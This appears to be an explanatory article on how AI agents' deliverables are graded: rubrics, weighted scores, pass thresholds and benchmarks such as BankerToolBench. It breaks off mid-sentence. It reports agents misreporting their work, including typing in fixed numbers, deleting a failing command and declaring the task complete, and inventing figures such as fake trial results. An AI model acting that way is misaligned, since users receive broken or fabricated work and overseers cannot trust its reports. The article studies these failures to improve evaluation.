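# Grading AI agents' finished work by the standards of the people who would use it, and how those standards change

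## What is graded when an AI agent delivers finished work

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal over many steps with little human intervention. It breaks the goal into smaller tasks, uses tools such as a code interpreter or a company database, and adjusts to what it finds. Businesses now give agents office work, and the agents return files such as spreadsheets, slide decks, contracts, and code changes. Evaluating that work means deciding whether a file is good enough, and for whom. The methods draw on software testing, educational measurement, and the reviewing that managers and clients do every day.

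*BankerToolBench* (Lau, Dücker and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on tasks drawn from the work of junior investment bankers. In one task, an agent had to build a merger model in Excel. A merger model combines the forecasts of two companies and shows whether a purchase would raise or lower the buyer's earnings per share. The banker wanted to see Datadog buying PagerDuty with all cash, with all stock, and with half of each. The agent did the arithmetic in a Python script and wrote only the results into the workbook, as fixed numbers. The script included a function for inserting Excel formulas, but the agent never called it. The file looked like a model, but if a banker changed the purchase price, none of the other numbers would update.

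If all of those numbers are right, the answer is correct, and anyone who redoes the sums will get the same earnings per share.

Whether an agent followed its instructions depends on who is reading them. In the request that Lau and colleagues quote, the banker asks for a merger model and three financing scenarios and does not mention formulas, although the agent's standing instructions explained how to recalculate a workbook that contains them. A literal reader could conclude that a workbook without formulas meets every item in the request, but a banker would say that the word "model" already implied formulas.

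The person who asked for the workbook would not use it if its results were typed in instead of calculated, because the terms of a deal change during negotiation and the workbook is meant to show what each change does. ICAEW's *20 principles for good spreadsheet practice* (2024), guidance from a professional body for chartered accountants, similarly recommends designing spreadsheets to cope with foreseeable changes in their values. It also suggests testing a spreadsheet by adjusting the inputs and checking whether the outputs change as expected, which is impossible when the results are typed in.

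The three answers can also differ in other ways. An agent can follow every instruction in a request for a slide deck and still put a wrong revenue figure on page four, and a manager in a hurry may send the deck to the client anyway. Acceptance therefore doesn't guarantee correctness. People accept wrong work when the error is hard to see, and the errors that Lau and colleagues found in agents' files were often the kind an expert catches only by checking the file closely.

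### Deliverables, stakeholders and rubrics

A *deliverable* is the finished work product that an agent hands over. Graders assess the deliverable, not the agent's account of it. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of booking a flight. The agent may report that it has booked the flight, but the grade depends on whether a reservation exists in the database. The agent with the merger model also reported its task complete. The guide adds that a grade describes a model together with its harness, the software that feeds the model its inputs and runs its tools. The same model may hand over a different file in another harness.

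A *stakeholder* is a person whose decision or interest depends on the deliverable. For the merger model, the stakeholders are the senior banker who asked for it and the banker's client. *Acceptance* is a stakeholder's decision to use the deliverable, send it on, pay for it or, for code, merge it into the main version of a program. An evaluation has to specify whether acceptance means as is or after light edits. A software maintainer who requests changes has rejected the current version but may well accept the next one, so an evaluation that gives the agent a single try measures whether the first version is accepted, rather than whether the work would eventually be used.

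Evaluators have no common definition of acceptance. *DeliverBench* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) comes close to one for whole projects. It has agents carry out business projects made up of many dependent tasks, then assesses the final package of files against what the recipient needs to review it, act on it or continue the work. Each criterion is labeled as correctness, completeness, consistency, professionalism or usability.

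A package of finished work can fail even when its parts seem fine. In one example, a client points out that a payment amount is wrong, and the agent records the correction in a change note. The note is accurate, but the payment schedule used for later calculations still has the old amount, so anyone who works from the schedule will use the wrong amount.

To grade deliverables consistently, evaluators use a *rubric*, which is a written list of criteria, usually weighted. The idea comes from education, where teachers use rubrics to mark essays and projects. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, lists four properties of a good rubric. The criteria are explicit, the rubric states how they relate to one another, they divide quality into independent units, and different graders can check each one and reach the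 same result.

A *criterion* is one checkable statement in a rubric. In *APEX-Agents* (2026), an evaluation covering investment banking, consulting and law, criteria are short, self-contained statements that a grader can mark true or false. *Rubricon* (2026), which describes a method for generating rubrics automatically, formally defines a rubric as a set of criteria, each paired with a weight for its relative importance. A grader gives each criterion a 1 or a 0, and the weighted marks yield a normalized score, which in the simplest version is the weight of the criteria passed divided by the total weight.

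A rubric for the merger model might have two lines. The first, worth 5 points, requires the right earnings per share in all three scenarios. The second, worth 10, requires those figures to change when someone changes the purchase price. The frozen workbook meets only the first, so it scores 5 out of 15, or 33%. Without the second line, the same file would score 100%, because a rubric covers only the faults its writers thought to include.

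A *reference deliverable* is a professional's own output for the same task. Unlike an answer key, it is one of many possible acceptable outputs. Evaluators use it partly to check their own materials, since a rubric that fails a professional's good work is probably flawed. For *APEX-Agents*, experts graded their reference deliverables by hand against each rubric to make sure that the request and the criteria matched.

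An *automated grader* is an AI model or agent that applies a rubric or compares deliverables in place of a person. Some authors also use the term for a software test, but a test runs fixed code and returns the same result each time. An AI model has to interpret each criterion, and its verdict can vary from one run to the next.

### What answer keys and software tests leave out

An answer key works when a question has one right answer and the answer is all anyone wants. A key for the merger model would contain a few earnings-per-share figures, and the frozen workbook would match them.

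Part of the banker's objection can become a software test once somebody has foreseen it. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026), which tests how well agents edit Office documents without damaging the rest of the file, includes a check that rejects a typed-in value where the task requires a formula. But according to the paper, checks for exact text, particular style identifiers or one way of writing a formula may also reject legitimate alternatives.

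Software tests can pass bad work and fail good work. The evidence is clearest for code, because code has more tests than any other kind of office work. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked maintainers of three open-source Python projects to review code changes written by agents. The changes had already passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used collection of real software issues with tests attached. The maintainers, who did not know whether a person or an AI had written a given change, rejected many of the agents' changes, mainly because they did not properly solve the problem, broke other code, or fell short of the project's quality standards.

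Some of these reasons concern correctness, and others concern code quality. A change that leaves the bug in place or breaks something else is incorrect even though it passed the tests. A poorly written change may work, but the people who have to maintain the code still don't want it. Better tests would catch more of the incorrect changes but would help less with the unwanted ones. Acceptance by maintainers is also less consistent than a test, which gives the same result each time. The maintainers rejected some human-written changes that the projects had merged years before.

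Tests that are too strict fail work that a stakeholder would accept. *SWE-sweep* (2026), an evaluation of whether agents can find and fix bugs on their own, states that any reasonable fix should pass the hidden tests, and gives examples of tests that broke this rule. One required the exact wording of an error message that the original programmer had made up. Another called a small helper function that existed only in the original fix. A third accepted only a two-part version number, so an equally correct fix that returned all three parts of "2.18.1" would fail. Anthropic describes a similar fault in Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. An agent could fail, even if its script was correct, because it saved the script somewhere other than the location the test assumed, although the task never specified one.

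Anthropic's guide also describes a case that is harder to judge. In a simulated airline booking task, a Claude model used a loophole in the airline's policy to get the customer a better result than the task's designers had foreseen. It failed the written test. Anthropic presents this as a better solution for the user, which it was, but the airline also has a stake and might not want an agent that finds loopholes in its policies. Whether the work was acceptable depends on who is judging it, and the test reflected an unstated choice about whose judgment counted.

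There is no quick test for most office work. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 teams that run agents in production or in pilot projects. Coding agents were a rare case where compilers and test suites could quickly check the work. An agent that handled insurance approvals got feedback only through real consequences, such as financial losses or delays for patients, which come too late to help anyone decide whether to send the current file.

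### What published evaluations have counted

Researchers have mostly measured what is easy to measure automatically. *The Measurement Imbalance in Agentic AI Evaluation Undermines Industry Productivity Claims* (Jafari Meimandi, Aránguiz-Dias and colleagues, 2025) reviews academic and industry publications from January 2023 to April 2025 on evaluating agents. Two reviewers independently screened 138 papers, agreeing on 85% of them, and a third settled the disagreements. The team then recorded whether each of the 84 remaining publications reported at least one measure in each of four categories.

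| Category | Examples of what counted | Share of the 84 publications |
|---|---|---|
| Technical | Task success, accuracy, speed | 83% |
| Safety and governance | Robustness, compliance, explainability | 53% |
| Human-centred | Trust, usability, fit with existing workflows | 30% |
| Economic | Cost savings, return on investment | 30% |

Technical measures appeared nearly three times as often as human-centred ones. Only 15% of the publications had both, and only 5% followed a system over time. Of the technical measures, 72% referred to an established benchmark, while 18% of the human-centred measures and 12% of the economic ones used a validated instrument.

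The imbalance is probably worse for acceptance than the table shows, because acceptance was not a category. A survey about trust counted as human-centred, and so did a rating from an AI model imitating a user. A publication could therefore be in the 30% even if no stakeholder had said whether they would use the work.

The review also has limitations. The reviewers recorded whether a study used a type of measure, not how much the study emphasised it, so one figure for response time counted as much as a whole study built on accuracy. Their search terms included "benchmark" and "metric", which favour technical papers, and their search ended before most of the large evaluations of professional deliverables came out. Jafari Meimandi and colleagues conclude that the industry's productivity claims are premature, but their count supports the narrower point that, up to early 2025, published evaluations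 seldom supplied the evidence needed to test those claims.

Teams with agents in use rely more on people. In a survey that accompanied the interviews, Pan and colleagues asked practitioners how they evaluate their deployed agents and allowed several answers. Human review was the most common at 74%, followed by AI models acting as judges at 52% and fixed rules at 42%. Only 31 people answered the question, so each figure could be off by fifteen points or more, and the order of the last two is uncertain. The interviews also suggest that teams rely on people, since every team that used an AI judge had people check some of its verdicts.

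People, or an AI model standing in for them, judge the quality of an agent's deliverable in three main ways. They can score it against a rubric, marking each written criterion as met or unmet and weighting the marks, as in *BankerToolBench*. They can also compare it with a professional's work for the same request and judge whether it is as good. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) and *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) both use this method. Finally, a stakeholder can accept or reject the deliverable by saying whether they would use it, as METR asked its maintainers to do.

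## How practitioners' judgement is turned into written criteria

Even a careful grader would have had to give the frozen merger model full marks if the rubric had never mentioned formulas. The faults a rubric covers depend on who wrote it and what they had in front of them. For *BankerToolBench*, published in April 2026, Lau and colleagues consulted 502 current and former investment bankers: 129 answered one survey, 193 answered another, 8 gave hour-long interviews, and 172 built the tasks and rubrics.

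### From a banker's week to a list of criteria

Before writing any criteria, the team used two surveys to decide which work to test. In the smaller survey, bankers reported spending more than half of a typical week on executing deals and preparing pitches, and they rated this work as more demanding than the rest. The larger survey listed junior bankers' tasks in random order. Respondents rated only the tasks they had done, judging how often each came up, how long it took, how much harm an error could do and how much skill it needed. They could also name tasks missing from the list.

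The team then used the ratings to set the mix of tasks. It averaged the answers on frequency and duration, rescaled the averages so that they could be added, and gave each kind of task a share of the places in proportion to its sum. If three kinds of task had sums of 1.5, 1.0 and 0.5, they would get a half, a third and a sixth of the places. A rare task therefore gets few places, even if one mistake in it could ruin a deal. Of the 100 tasks in the final set, 37 are financial modelling, 30 are valuation and 27 are materials for clients.

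A banker then wrote and completed each task. These bankers needed at least two years in the industry, a pass on a test, and a day of training in writing rubrics. For each task, the banker chose a job they had once done at their bank, wrote the request much as a senior colleague had put it, and did the work with the data and tools the agents would have. This took five hours on average and up to 21. The result became the reference deliverable, and the banker added a step-by-step account of the judgement calls behind it.

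Next, the team ran an AI agent on the same request, and the banker compared the agent's files with their own and drafted a rubric. This order makes sense because doing the work first gives bankers their own standard before they see the agent's version. The agent's version then shows them faults they might not have thought to rule out. For example, a banker who would never type results into a merger model may not think to forbid it until an agent does it.

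Each criterion has a weight of 1 (nice to have), 3 (minor), 5 (major) or 10 (critical), and a rubric has about 150 criteria on average. The most experienced bankers agreed on six categories. Lau and colleagues also had bankers grade agents' work on 13 of the tasks by hand, using 1,356 criteria.

| Category | What the criteria check | Share of the 1,356 criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Client readiness and presentation | Layout, naming, colour coding, polish | 34% |
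| Technical correctness | Method, working formulas, key figures | 26% |
| Instruction following | Files, assumptions and formats that the request specified | 17% |
| Transparency and auditability | Sources, stated assumptions | 12% |
| Internal consistency | Matching names and numbers across files and slides | 10% |
| Risk and compliance | Risks, caveats, legal disclaimers | 1% |

These shares count criteria and ignore their weights. Presentation has the most lines, but technical correctness has the highest target weight.

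Three more bankers then reviewed each task. The first commented on or directly edited the request, the reference deliverable and the rubric, and the author revised them until both were satisfied. The other two voted to accept or reject the task, and if either rejected it, it went back for more work. Reviewers looked for criteria that were missing, ambiguous, repetitive or too closely fitted to one AI output. They also checked the reference deliverable, where a weakness often pointed to a fault in the rubric or the request. The builders spent over 5,700 hours on the project, and many of their draft tasks were left out of the final set.

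### Why the bankers needed templates

This process followed a failed first attempt, in which committees of bankers graded each other's deliverables, and some made by AI, without a checklist. Different bankers found different flaws in the same file. When the committees tried to write rubrics, they struggled to agree, and the criteria for similar tasks varied haphazardly.

Bankers who find different flaws may still agree. One may notice a wrong growth rate and another an unlabelled tab, and each may accept the other's point on hearing it. Part of the problem was certainly that bankers overlooked things. In a later exercise, bankers chose between pairs of AI deliverables, and many admitted afterwards that they had not checked whether the key values in a workbook were formulas. A long written list helps prevent such oversights, and the rubrics grew past 100 criteria as reviewers kept finding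 details that shorter versions left out.

Similar tasks also need similar rubrics, because otherwise a low score on one valuation task may only mean that its rubric's author was stricter. A longer list of criteria doesn't ensure this similarity. Lau and colleagues therefore gave the bankers draft criteria from a language model, which they could adapt to the task. They also set targets for the weight and number of criteria in each category, based on senior bankers' views of what mattered most. For common types of task, they supplied templates with blanks for the key values. A template for a leveraged buyout, in which the buyer borrows much of the purchase price, might have blanks for the target company's earnings and debt.

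The aids made the rubrics more uniform but less independent of one another. If two bankers both require a model to show its sources, that is much weaker evidence that the profession cares about sources when they kept the line from the same AI draft than when each wrote it alone. Reviewers also worked from a finished rubric instead of writing their own, so approval from four bankers is weaker evidence than four separately written rubrics would be. Because the targets came from senior bankers, the heavy weight on technical correctness across 100 tasks reflects one early decision more than 100 separate ones. A direct test would be to have some bankers write rubrics without the aids and see which criteria they leave out or add.

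The exact weights probably matter less than the choice of criteria. When the team tripled the weight of each category in turn, no model moved more than one place in the ranking, though this test cannot show whether any criteria are missing.

### Criteria from job posts, finished documents and hidden problems

For simpler work, a rubric can start from the client's job post. *UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses 322 jobs that clients posted and paid for on Upwork, a freelance marketplace. Highly rated freelancers turned each job into 5 to 20 criteria, each labelled critical, important, optional or pitfall. A deliverable must meet the critical criteria to be acceptable. Pitfalls are faults to avoid, such as factual errors or work that strays from the job. Short lists suit these jobs because they are fixed-price and fairly simple, and many posts already state acceptance rules. For example,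 one client asked for six advantages and three disadvantages, each under 42 characters.

The freelancers who wrote the rubrics did not see the client's messages with the person who originally did the job, or the work the client paid for. If a client changed the request halfway through, or was happy to pay for work that didn't fully match the post, the rubric doesn't reflect it. The jobs and payments are real, but the criteria are another freelancer's interpretation of what the client wanted.

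Requests also leave out whatever the profession takes for granted. In *FinProBench*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for these unstated standards in 1,723 public documents from China's financial industry, with at least 20 for each of 57 occupations. A language model listed the features of each document, and the team kept those that appeared in at least 60% of an occupation's documents. Brokers' research reports always have a section on risks, for example, so a rubric for an equity analyst can require one even if the request doesn't mention it. About 65% of the criteria for a task come from the occupation's general list, and a model writes the rest for that task.

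Wang and colleagues tested these criteria, and an equal number written by a model that saw only the request, against standards taken from documents they had held back. In 30 occupations whose documents are common online, the criteria drawn from documents covered 90.7% of the standards and the model's covered 89.2%. In 27 more specialised occupations, the figures were 99.1% and 78.0%. A general model seems to write good criteria for common documents such as research reports, but worse ones for statutory formats and firms' internal documents.

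The test favours the document-based method, since the standards it had to cover also came from documents. The test shows that the method recovers what professionals usually write, which may not be what their readers need. The 60% filter will keep a disclaimer that every firm copies but drop an unusual check that appears in one report in ten, even if that check saves a client from a bad investment. No practitioners independently annotated the results.

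Criteria taken from a professional's work can also automatically favour that professional. Each task in *FinProBench* comes with a human deliverable, and the full task rubric draws on it. Wang and colleagues call a human win under this rubric "close to tautological". For their main comparison, they used only the general list of criteria for the occupation, which they had built from other documents. The human deliverables averaged 73.7 out of 100 and three AI agents between 69.6 and 70.3, a gap too small to be conclusive with 20 tasks. This comparison is fairer, but people still have some advantage because the list describes how human professionals usually write, and an agent gets no credit for a useful idea that most of them leave out.

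A problem specific to one client won't show up in the request or in a stack of typical documents. In the tax edition of Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a set of 50 assignments for AI agents, a client named Anna asks whether to sell her condo in October 2026 or January 2027. She moved out in August 2024. Under the usual US rule, an owner who has lived in a home for two of the five years before the sale can exclude up to $250,000 of the gain from tax. Both of Anna's dates qualify, but she could lose the exclusion if the sale is delayed past the end of August 2027, and she doesn't know to ask about that. OpenAI's Astra model failed to mention the deadline in all five attempts, while Anthropic's Opus mentioned it in all five.

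The criteria for these assignments cover consequential issues like this one as well as calculations and evidence. Tax experts can write these criteria because they also build the client's records. In another assignment, the client believes his company operates only in Alabama, but a dispatch log in the files shows crews working in five states. Other experts review each assignment in three layers to check that it is correct, complete and solvable. The method works for problems that the assignment's author planted or noticed, but an agent that found a real problem the author had overlooked might get no credit for it.

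Rewarding agents for what nobody requested can conflict with other rubrics. Lau and colleagues instruct their agents not to expand the scope of the work, and Yi and colleagues list straying from the job as a pitfall. The two aims are compatible if the criteria distinguish between mentioning a problem and doing extra work. Anna can read one sentence about a deadline in a few seconds, but ten unrequested pages on estate planning would take her an evening, and she might have to pay for them.

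### What experts, lay users and models write down

Criteria differ a great deal depending on who writes them. In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used such services and five language models to write criteria for AI answers in those two fields. Each person and model wrote a first set after reading only the request, then revised it after seeing three AI answers.

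For one request, about breakfast cereal, a dietitian required the recommended cereals to have less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A lay user wanted every ingredient and all the nutrition facts. A language model generated a criterion requiring a detailed assessment of the added sugar and its possible effects. All three criteria are reasonable, but only the dietitian's would help a grader who knows nothing about nutrition to reject a bad recommendation.

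The lay users wrote more about cost, plain language and layout. The dietitians at first wrote no criteria about whether an answer was easy to understand, but added an average of 4.2 each after reading the answers. The models' criteria mostly restated the request and later described what the answers already contained. Describing the answers is risky because a criterion copied from a flawed answer can reward the flaw.

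Some of the models' criteria contradicted the experts'. One model's criteria required an answer to explain the glycemic index, a measure of how quickly a food raises blood sugar, while a dietitian wanted the term left out. A teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step of an equation, but a model's criteria required the next steps as well. Both models' criteria favored a fuller answer, but a fuller hint is worse because a student who gets all the steps has nothing left to work out.

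Szymanski and colleagues recommend asking experts for criteria before they see any output, since people tend to adapt their criteria to the outputs they see. But experts also notice errors in outputs that they didn't foresee. One dietitian ruled out paleo diets and carb cycling only after an AI answer had suggested them. The bankers get some of both benefits by doing the task themselves before looking at an agent's attempt.

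The study was small and used chat answers instead of files. Its models date from 2024 and had only a simple instruction. The researchers also did not test whether anyone's criteria led to better grading. Newer models can probably do better where the conventions are public, as the results for the 30 common occupations in *FinProBench* suggest. Still, the study is a reason to be cautious about the AI drafts the bankers used. If a draft mostly restates the request, the bankers have to supply the unwritten standards themselves, and a list that already looks complete may make them less likely to try.

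### Common faults in rubrics

Experts can also write bad criteria. In *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026), experts criticised 85 rubrics from five collections, some written by people and some by models. A language model proposed groupings for the first comments, and the experts revised them over four rounds, ending with nine types of fault. The examples below are based on those in the paper.

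| Fault | Example | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Vague | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed" | Graders use their own idea of clear |
| Uncheckable | The totals for 30 invoices must be correct, but the rubric doesn't give them | Graders have to redo the sums or guess |
| Bundled | One ten-point line for a clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging summary | Nobody knows what an accurate but dull summary should get |
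| Missing | The request is for an email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone and grammar | An email with no subject line gets full marks |
| Rigid | A program must use one particular library | An equally good program fails |
| Overlapping | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and ease of understanding | One quality counts three times |
| Easy to inflate | Points for listing ten pros and ten cons | Padding raises the score |
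| Off target | A haiku must include five academic citations | A good haiku fails |
| Badly weighted | A decision memo gets 15 points for its filename, one figure and its headings, and 1 for the right recommendation | A memo with the wrong recommendation can keep 15 of 16 points |

Fixing one fault in a rubric can create another. Splitting a bundled criterion makes the rubric longer and overlaps more likely. Replacing "professional formatting" with an exact font and colour removes the vagueness, but good work in a different style then fails. Wang and colleagues chose not to break every criterion down into single facts, because a complex financial task could then need more than 1,000 criteria.

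Bad weights are harder to spot, since every line of the rubric may look sensible. Aich and colleagues check them with a measure from personnel psychology called the content validity ratio. A panel of *N* experts says whether each criterion is essential. If *n* of them say yes, the ratio is

(*n* − *N*/2) ÷ (*N*/2).

The ratio runs from −1, when no panelist considers the criterion essential, to +1, when all of them do. On a panel of five, four votes for "essential" give 0.6 and one vote gives −0.6. In a well-weighted rubric, criteria with higher ratios should carry more points.

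The team applied this to 60 rubrics written by human experts, half from *GDPval* and half from Terminal-Bench. In 12 of them the panel rated all the criteria alike, so there was no ranking to compare. In 10 of the other 48, the criteria that the panel rated less essential tended to carry more points. The panel was a language model playing five specialists, so the result shows that the model and the human authors ranked the criteria differently. The model may have been wrong in some of those cases, which a panel of real practitioners could check.

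Language models are also unreliable at finding faults in a rubric by reading it. Aich and colleagues deliberately damaged good rubrics and asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault, or to say that there was none. It was right 56.7% of the time, but it recognised only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound and never correctly identified the fault in the 60 rubrics whose criteria they had made uncheckable. Lau and colleagues use a language model to flag problems such as overlapping and bundled criteria before each human review. The model may be better at this narrower task, but the test supports their choice to leave the final decision to people.

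### Whose standard the criteria capture

Even a rubric without these faults reflects somebody's idea of good work. In the case of Lau and colleagues, most of the criteria come from people who do the work rather than those who decide whether to use it. Of the bankers who built the tasks, 85% were analysts or associates, who prepare models and decks, and only 13% were vice presidents, directors or managing directors, who usually receive them. Junior bankers do know a lot about what their bosses send back, and senior bankers helped to set the weights. In the larger survey, which shaped the mix of tasks, 73% of respondents had left the industry.

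No one took part as a client of the bank or as a regulator. Only 11 of the 1,356 criteria in the hand-graded tasks concern risk and compliance. That may be right for a junior banker's spreadsheet, which others will check before it leaves the bank. But criteria weighted this way would be a poor guide to whether a regulator would accept a filing, since a regulator may tolerate an ugly document but not a missing disclosure. The people who eventually use the work may have different priorities still, like the lay users who wanted affordable food and plain language.

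Firms also differ in house style. One rubric required a pitch deck to use a standard blue palette that matched the formatting standards of "XYZ bank", and an agent failed that criterion because it had used Netflix red. Lau and colleagues had bankers from several institutions review the rubrics to make them reflect shared standards. When they also added the unwritten conventions and formatting guidance to the requests, the agents' scores improved, so the agents had lost some points for not knowing conventions they hadn't been told. The agents still produced wrong financial logic and broken formulas, which would be unacceptable at any bank. A firm that borrows a public rubric could keep the criteria about formulas and replace those about colours with its own.

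Another approach is to ask the particular stakeholder. In *ARCANE*, Masters, Grześkiewicz and Albrecht (2026) train a language model to ask the stakeholder a few questions before the work starts and turn the answers into weighted criteria. The training penalises unnecessary questions, because each one takes up the stakeholder's time. However, a language model also wrote the stakeholder's answers in the training conversations, so that they would lead to an existing rubric. Masters and colleagues therefore show how such a system could work, but not whether busy clients can explain what they want.

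Clients can't explain everything that matters to them. Anna could have told an interviewer how soon she needed the money from her condo and how much paperwork she was willing to read, but she couldn't have asked for a warning about the August 2027 deadline, because she didn't know about it.

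## From a list of criteria to accept or reject

A grader who marks every line of a rubric for a banker's file ends up with about 150 passes and fails. The senior banker who asked for the file still has to decide whether to send it. Evaluators can turn the marks into a verdict in several ways, two of which can give opposite verdicts on the same file.

### The weighted score

For *BankerToolBench*, Lau and colleagues use the simplest weighted score, expressed out of 100:

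score = 100 × (weight of the criteria passed ÷ weight of all the criteria).

An agent's overall score is its average over the 100 tasks.

Suppose the rubric for a merger model has 10 critical criteria worth 10 points each, 40 major ones worth 5, 60 minor ones worth 3 and 40 nice-to-have ones worth 1. Together, the 150 criteria are worth 100 + 200 + 180 + 40 = 520 points.

A model the banker can't use can score higher than one the banker may well accept. One agent's model fails a single critical criterion, because its results don't change when someone changes the purchase price. It still earns 510 of the 520 points and scores 98.1. Another agent's model, which the banker may well accept, has clumsy tab names and columns that are too narrow. It fails all 40 nice-to-have criteria, so it earns 480 points and scores 92.3.

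This happens because the formula lets small merits make up for a fatal fault. A critical criterion is worth the same as ten nice-to-have ones, so meeting ten of those offsets a broken model. Raising the critical weight from 10 to 100 would put the two files in the right order, but the broken model would still score 93.0, which most people would take for a pass, against 97.2 for the other file.

A serious fault often makes the work fail more than one criterion, which lowers the score sharply. The frozen merger model scored 22 out of 100 on its real rubric. In another task, an agent was making a one-page slide about Zoom when its script crashed on a command for styling table borders. The agent deleted the command, declared the task complete and scored 11. The weighted score is most misleading when a fatal fault is isolated, such as one wrong number in otherwise good work.

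### Rules for passing

An evaluator can use a rule to decide whether to accept or reject a file based on the criteria. The simplest rule is to reject any file that fails a critical criterion, as Yi and colleagues do for freelance jobs. For *BankerToolBench*, bankers reviewed every criterion with a weight of 10 to confirm that a file failing it would be unacceptable to share with a client. Another rule sets a threshold, such as a score of 80. The strictest rule requires the file to pass every criterion.

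The table applies these rules to four files graded on the 520-point rubric.

| What the file fails | Score | No critical failures | Score of at least 80 | Every criterion passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One critical criterion | 98.1 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| All 40 nice-to-have criteria | 92.3 | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| All 10 critical criteria | 80.8 | Reject | Accept | Reject |
| Everything except the 10 critical criteria | 19.2 | Accept | Reject | Reject |

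A file that fails all ten critical criteria still clears the threshold, because the other 140 criteria are worth 420 points. A file could also pass the ten critical criteria and nothing else, in which case it would have no fatal fault on the list but would contain hardly anything. Lau and colleagues likewise note that, under their own rule, passing every critical criterion shows only that a file has no critical failures, and that even a file scoring above 95 may not be ready for a client. An evaluator who required both a score of 80 and no critical failures would accept only the file with the clumsy tab names, which is probably what the banker would do.

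Requiring every criterion suits a short list of things the client insists on. It becomes very severe as the list grows. If an agent passes each of ten criteria 95% of the time, and the criteria are independent, it passes all ten with probability

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60.

With 150 such criteria, it would pass them all about once in 2,200 attempts. To pass all 150 half the time, it would need to pass each one 99.5% of the time.

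Real criteria are correlated. A workbook without formulas, for example, fails many of them at once. If the agent always passed or failed the ten criteria together, it would pass all ten 95% of the time, instead of the 60% expected if they were independent. Results on real rubrics usually fall between these figures, so the average pass rate per criterion isn't enough to work out the share of acceptable files.

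Grading mistakes compound in the same way. The automated grader in *BankerToolBench* matched the bankers' marks on 88.2% of criteria. If every mark had the same independent chance of being wrong, a flawless file would pass ten critical criteria only 28% of the time. Some of the critical failures in the results may therefore be grading errors.

A bank that gives an agent the same kind of work every week also needs to know whether the agent succeeds every time. An agent that passes a task on 80% of its attempts passes three times in a row only 51% of the time. Some evaluations instead report the share of tasks on which at least one of several attempts passes. That is useful when someone can quickly pick out the good attempt, but checking three merger models could take a banker most of a day.

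### BankerToolBench's results under each rule

Lau and colleagues ran nine models three times on each task. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 came first, and its results depend heavily on the rule.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Average weighted score | 58.1 |
| Tasks with no critical failure | 2% |
| Tasks scoring above the threshold of 80, on a single run | 16% |
| Tasks scoring above the threshold on all three runs | 13% |

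Only 2% of the files had no critical failure, but 16% cleared the threshold, so at least seven in eight of those that cleared it failed a critical criterion. Lau and colleagues set the threshold to predict whether a banker would use a file after light edits, while the critical criteria concern whether it can be sent to a client. A banker might fix a single wrong figure in minutes and still be right to call the file unacceptable until it is fixed.

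GPT-5.4 passed all three runs on 13% of tasks, which is high for an agent that passes only 16% of single attempts. If every task were equally hard and the runs were independent, it would pass all three on about 0.4% of tasks. Instead, roughly 39 of its 48 passing files came from 13 tasks. A bank that knew which tasks those were could rely on the agent for them much more than the overall pass rate suggests.

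The rule against critical failures hardly separates the models. All of Gemini 2.5 Pro's files had a critical failure, as did 99% of files from the other seven models. The models' average scores ranged from 29.4 to 56.1, and their order was the same in all three runs. The weighted score is therefore better for ranking agents that all fall well short, though it is a poor basis for deciding whether to send a particular file.

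Scores also varied by type of task. The average across all nine AI models was 57.5 for lists of possible buyers or takeover targets, 35.2 for merger models and 34.4 for capitalisation tables, which set out who owns a company and how it is financed. Each average covers at most six tasks.

The team used language models to find the earliest clear mistake in each of GPT-5.4's failed attempts and sort the mistakes into groups that people had reviewed. Faulty scripts and formulas accounted for 41%, often because the agent removed whatever caused an error instead of fixing it. Mistakes in financial reasoning made up 27%. In 18% the agent gave up looking for data, and in 13% it invented figures.

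These faults take different amounts of time to find and repair, which a criterion's weight doesn't measure. One agent added $75 million of cost savings to a company's revenue instead of subtracting it from expenses, so every figure that depended on revenue was wrong. Another gave a company's revenue as $189.5 billion on one slide and $201.0 billion on the next, which a banker could correct quickly once they noticed it. A third couldn't find filings for a drug company and filled a comparison table with made-up trial results. Replacing those numbers might be quick, but a banker who discovers one invented figure has to check all the others.

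Newer models score higher. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, ran its M3 model on the public tasks, and LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists M3's score as 76.1. MiniMax ran the agent with different software and graded the work with its own M2.7 model, so the 18-point lead over GPT-5.4 may partly reflect the grading. The average also doesn't show how many files reached the passing score of 80. If every file scored 76, none would pass, but if 60 of 100 files scored 90 and the other 40 scored 55, the average would be the same and 60% would pass.

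The gap between average score and pass rate is much smaller in another test of banking work. Mercor's *Best AI models for investment banking analyst agents* lists Gemini 3.7 Flash first, with an average score of 77.1% and 71.3% of tasks passed on a single attempt. Claude Opus 5.5 averages 73.7% and passes 69.3%. These results come from *APEX-Agents*, whose original banking tasks typically had fewer than three criteria each, according to Lau and colleagues. A file graded on so few criteria is unlikely to earn most of the credit and still fail.

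### Where the threshold of 80 came from

Lau and colleagues based the threshold on bankers' opinions of whole files. They collected 172 ratings from 21 bankers, who reviewed deliverables from GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 without using the rubrics. The bankers rated how close each file was to something they would send to their boss, from 1 for unusable to 5 for sendable as is. They also said whether they would start again or work from the file, and how likely a bad outcome would be if they submitted it unchanged.

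The bankers rated none of the files sendable as is. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* adds that more than half of the bankers would use the output as a starting point. The 500 in the headline are the bankers who contributed to the whole project. So a file can save a banker some work without being close to acceptable.

Since no file earned a 5, the team counted a 4, for light edits, as acceptable too. It then looked for the score that best separated acceptable files from the rest, using a ratio called the relative risk:

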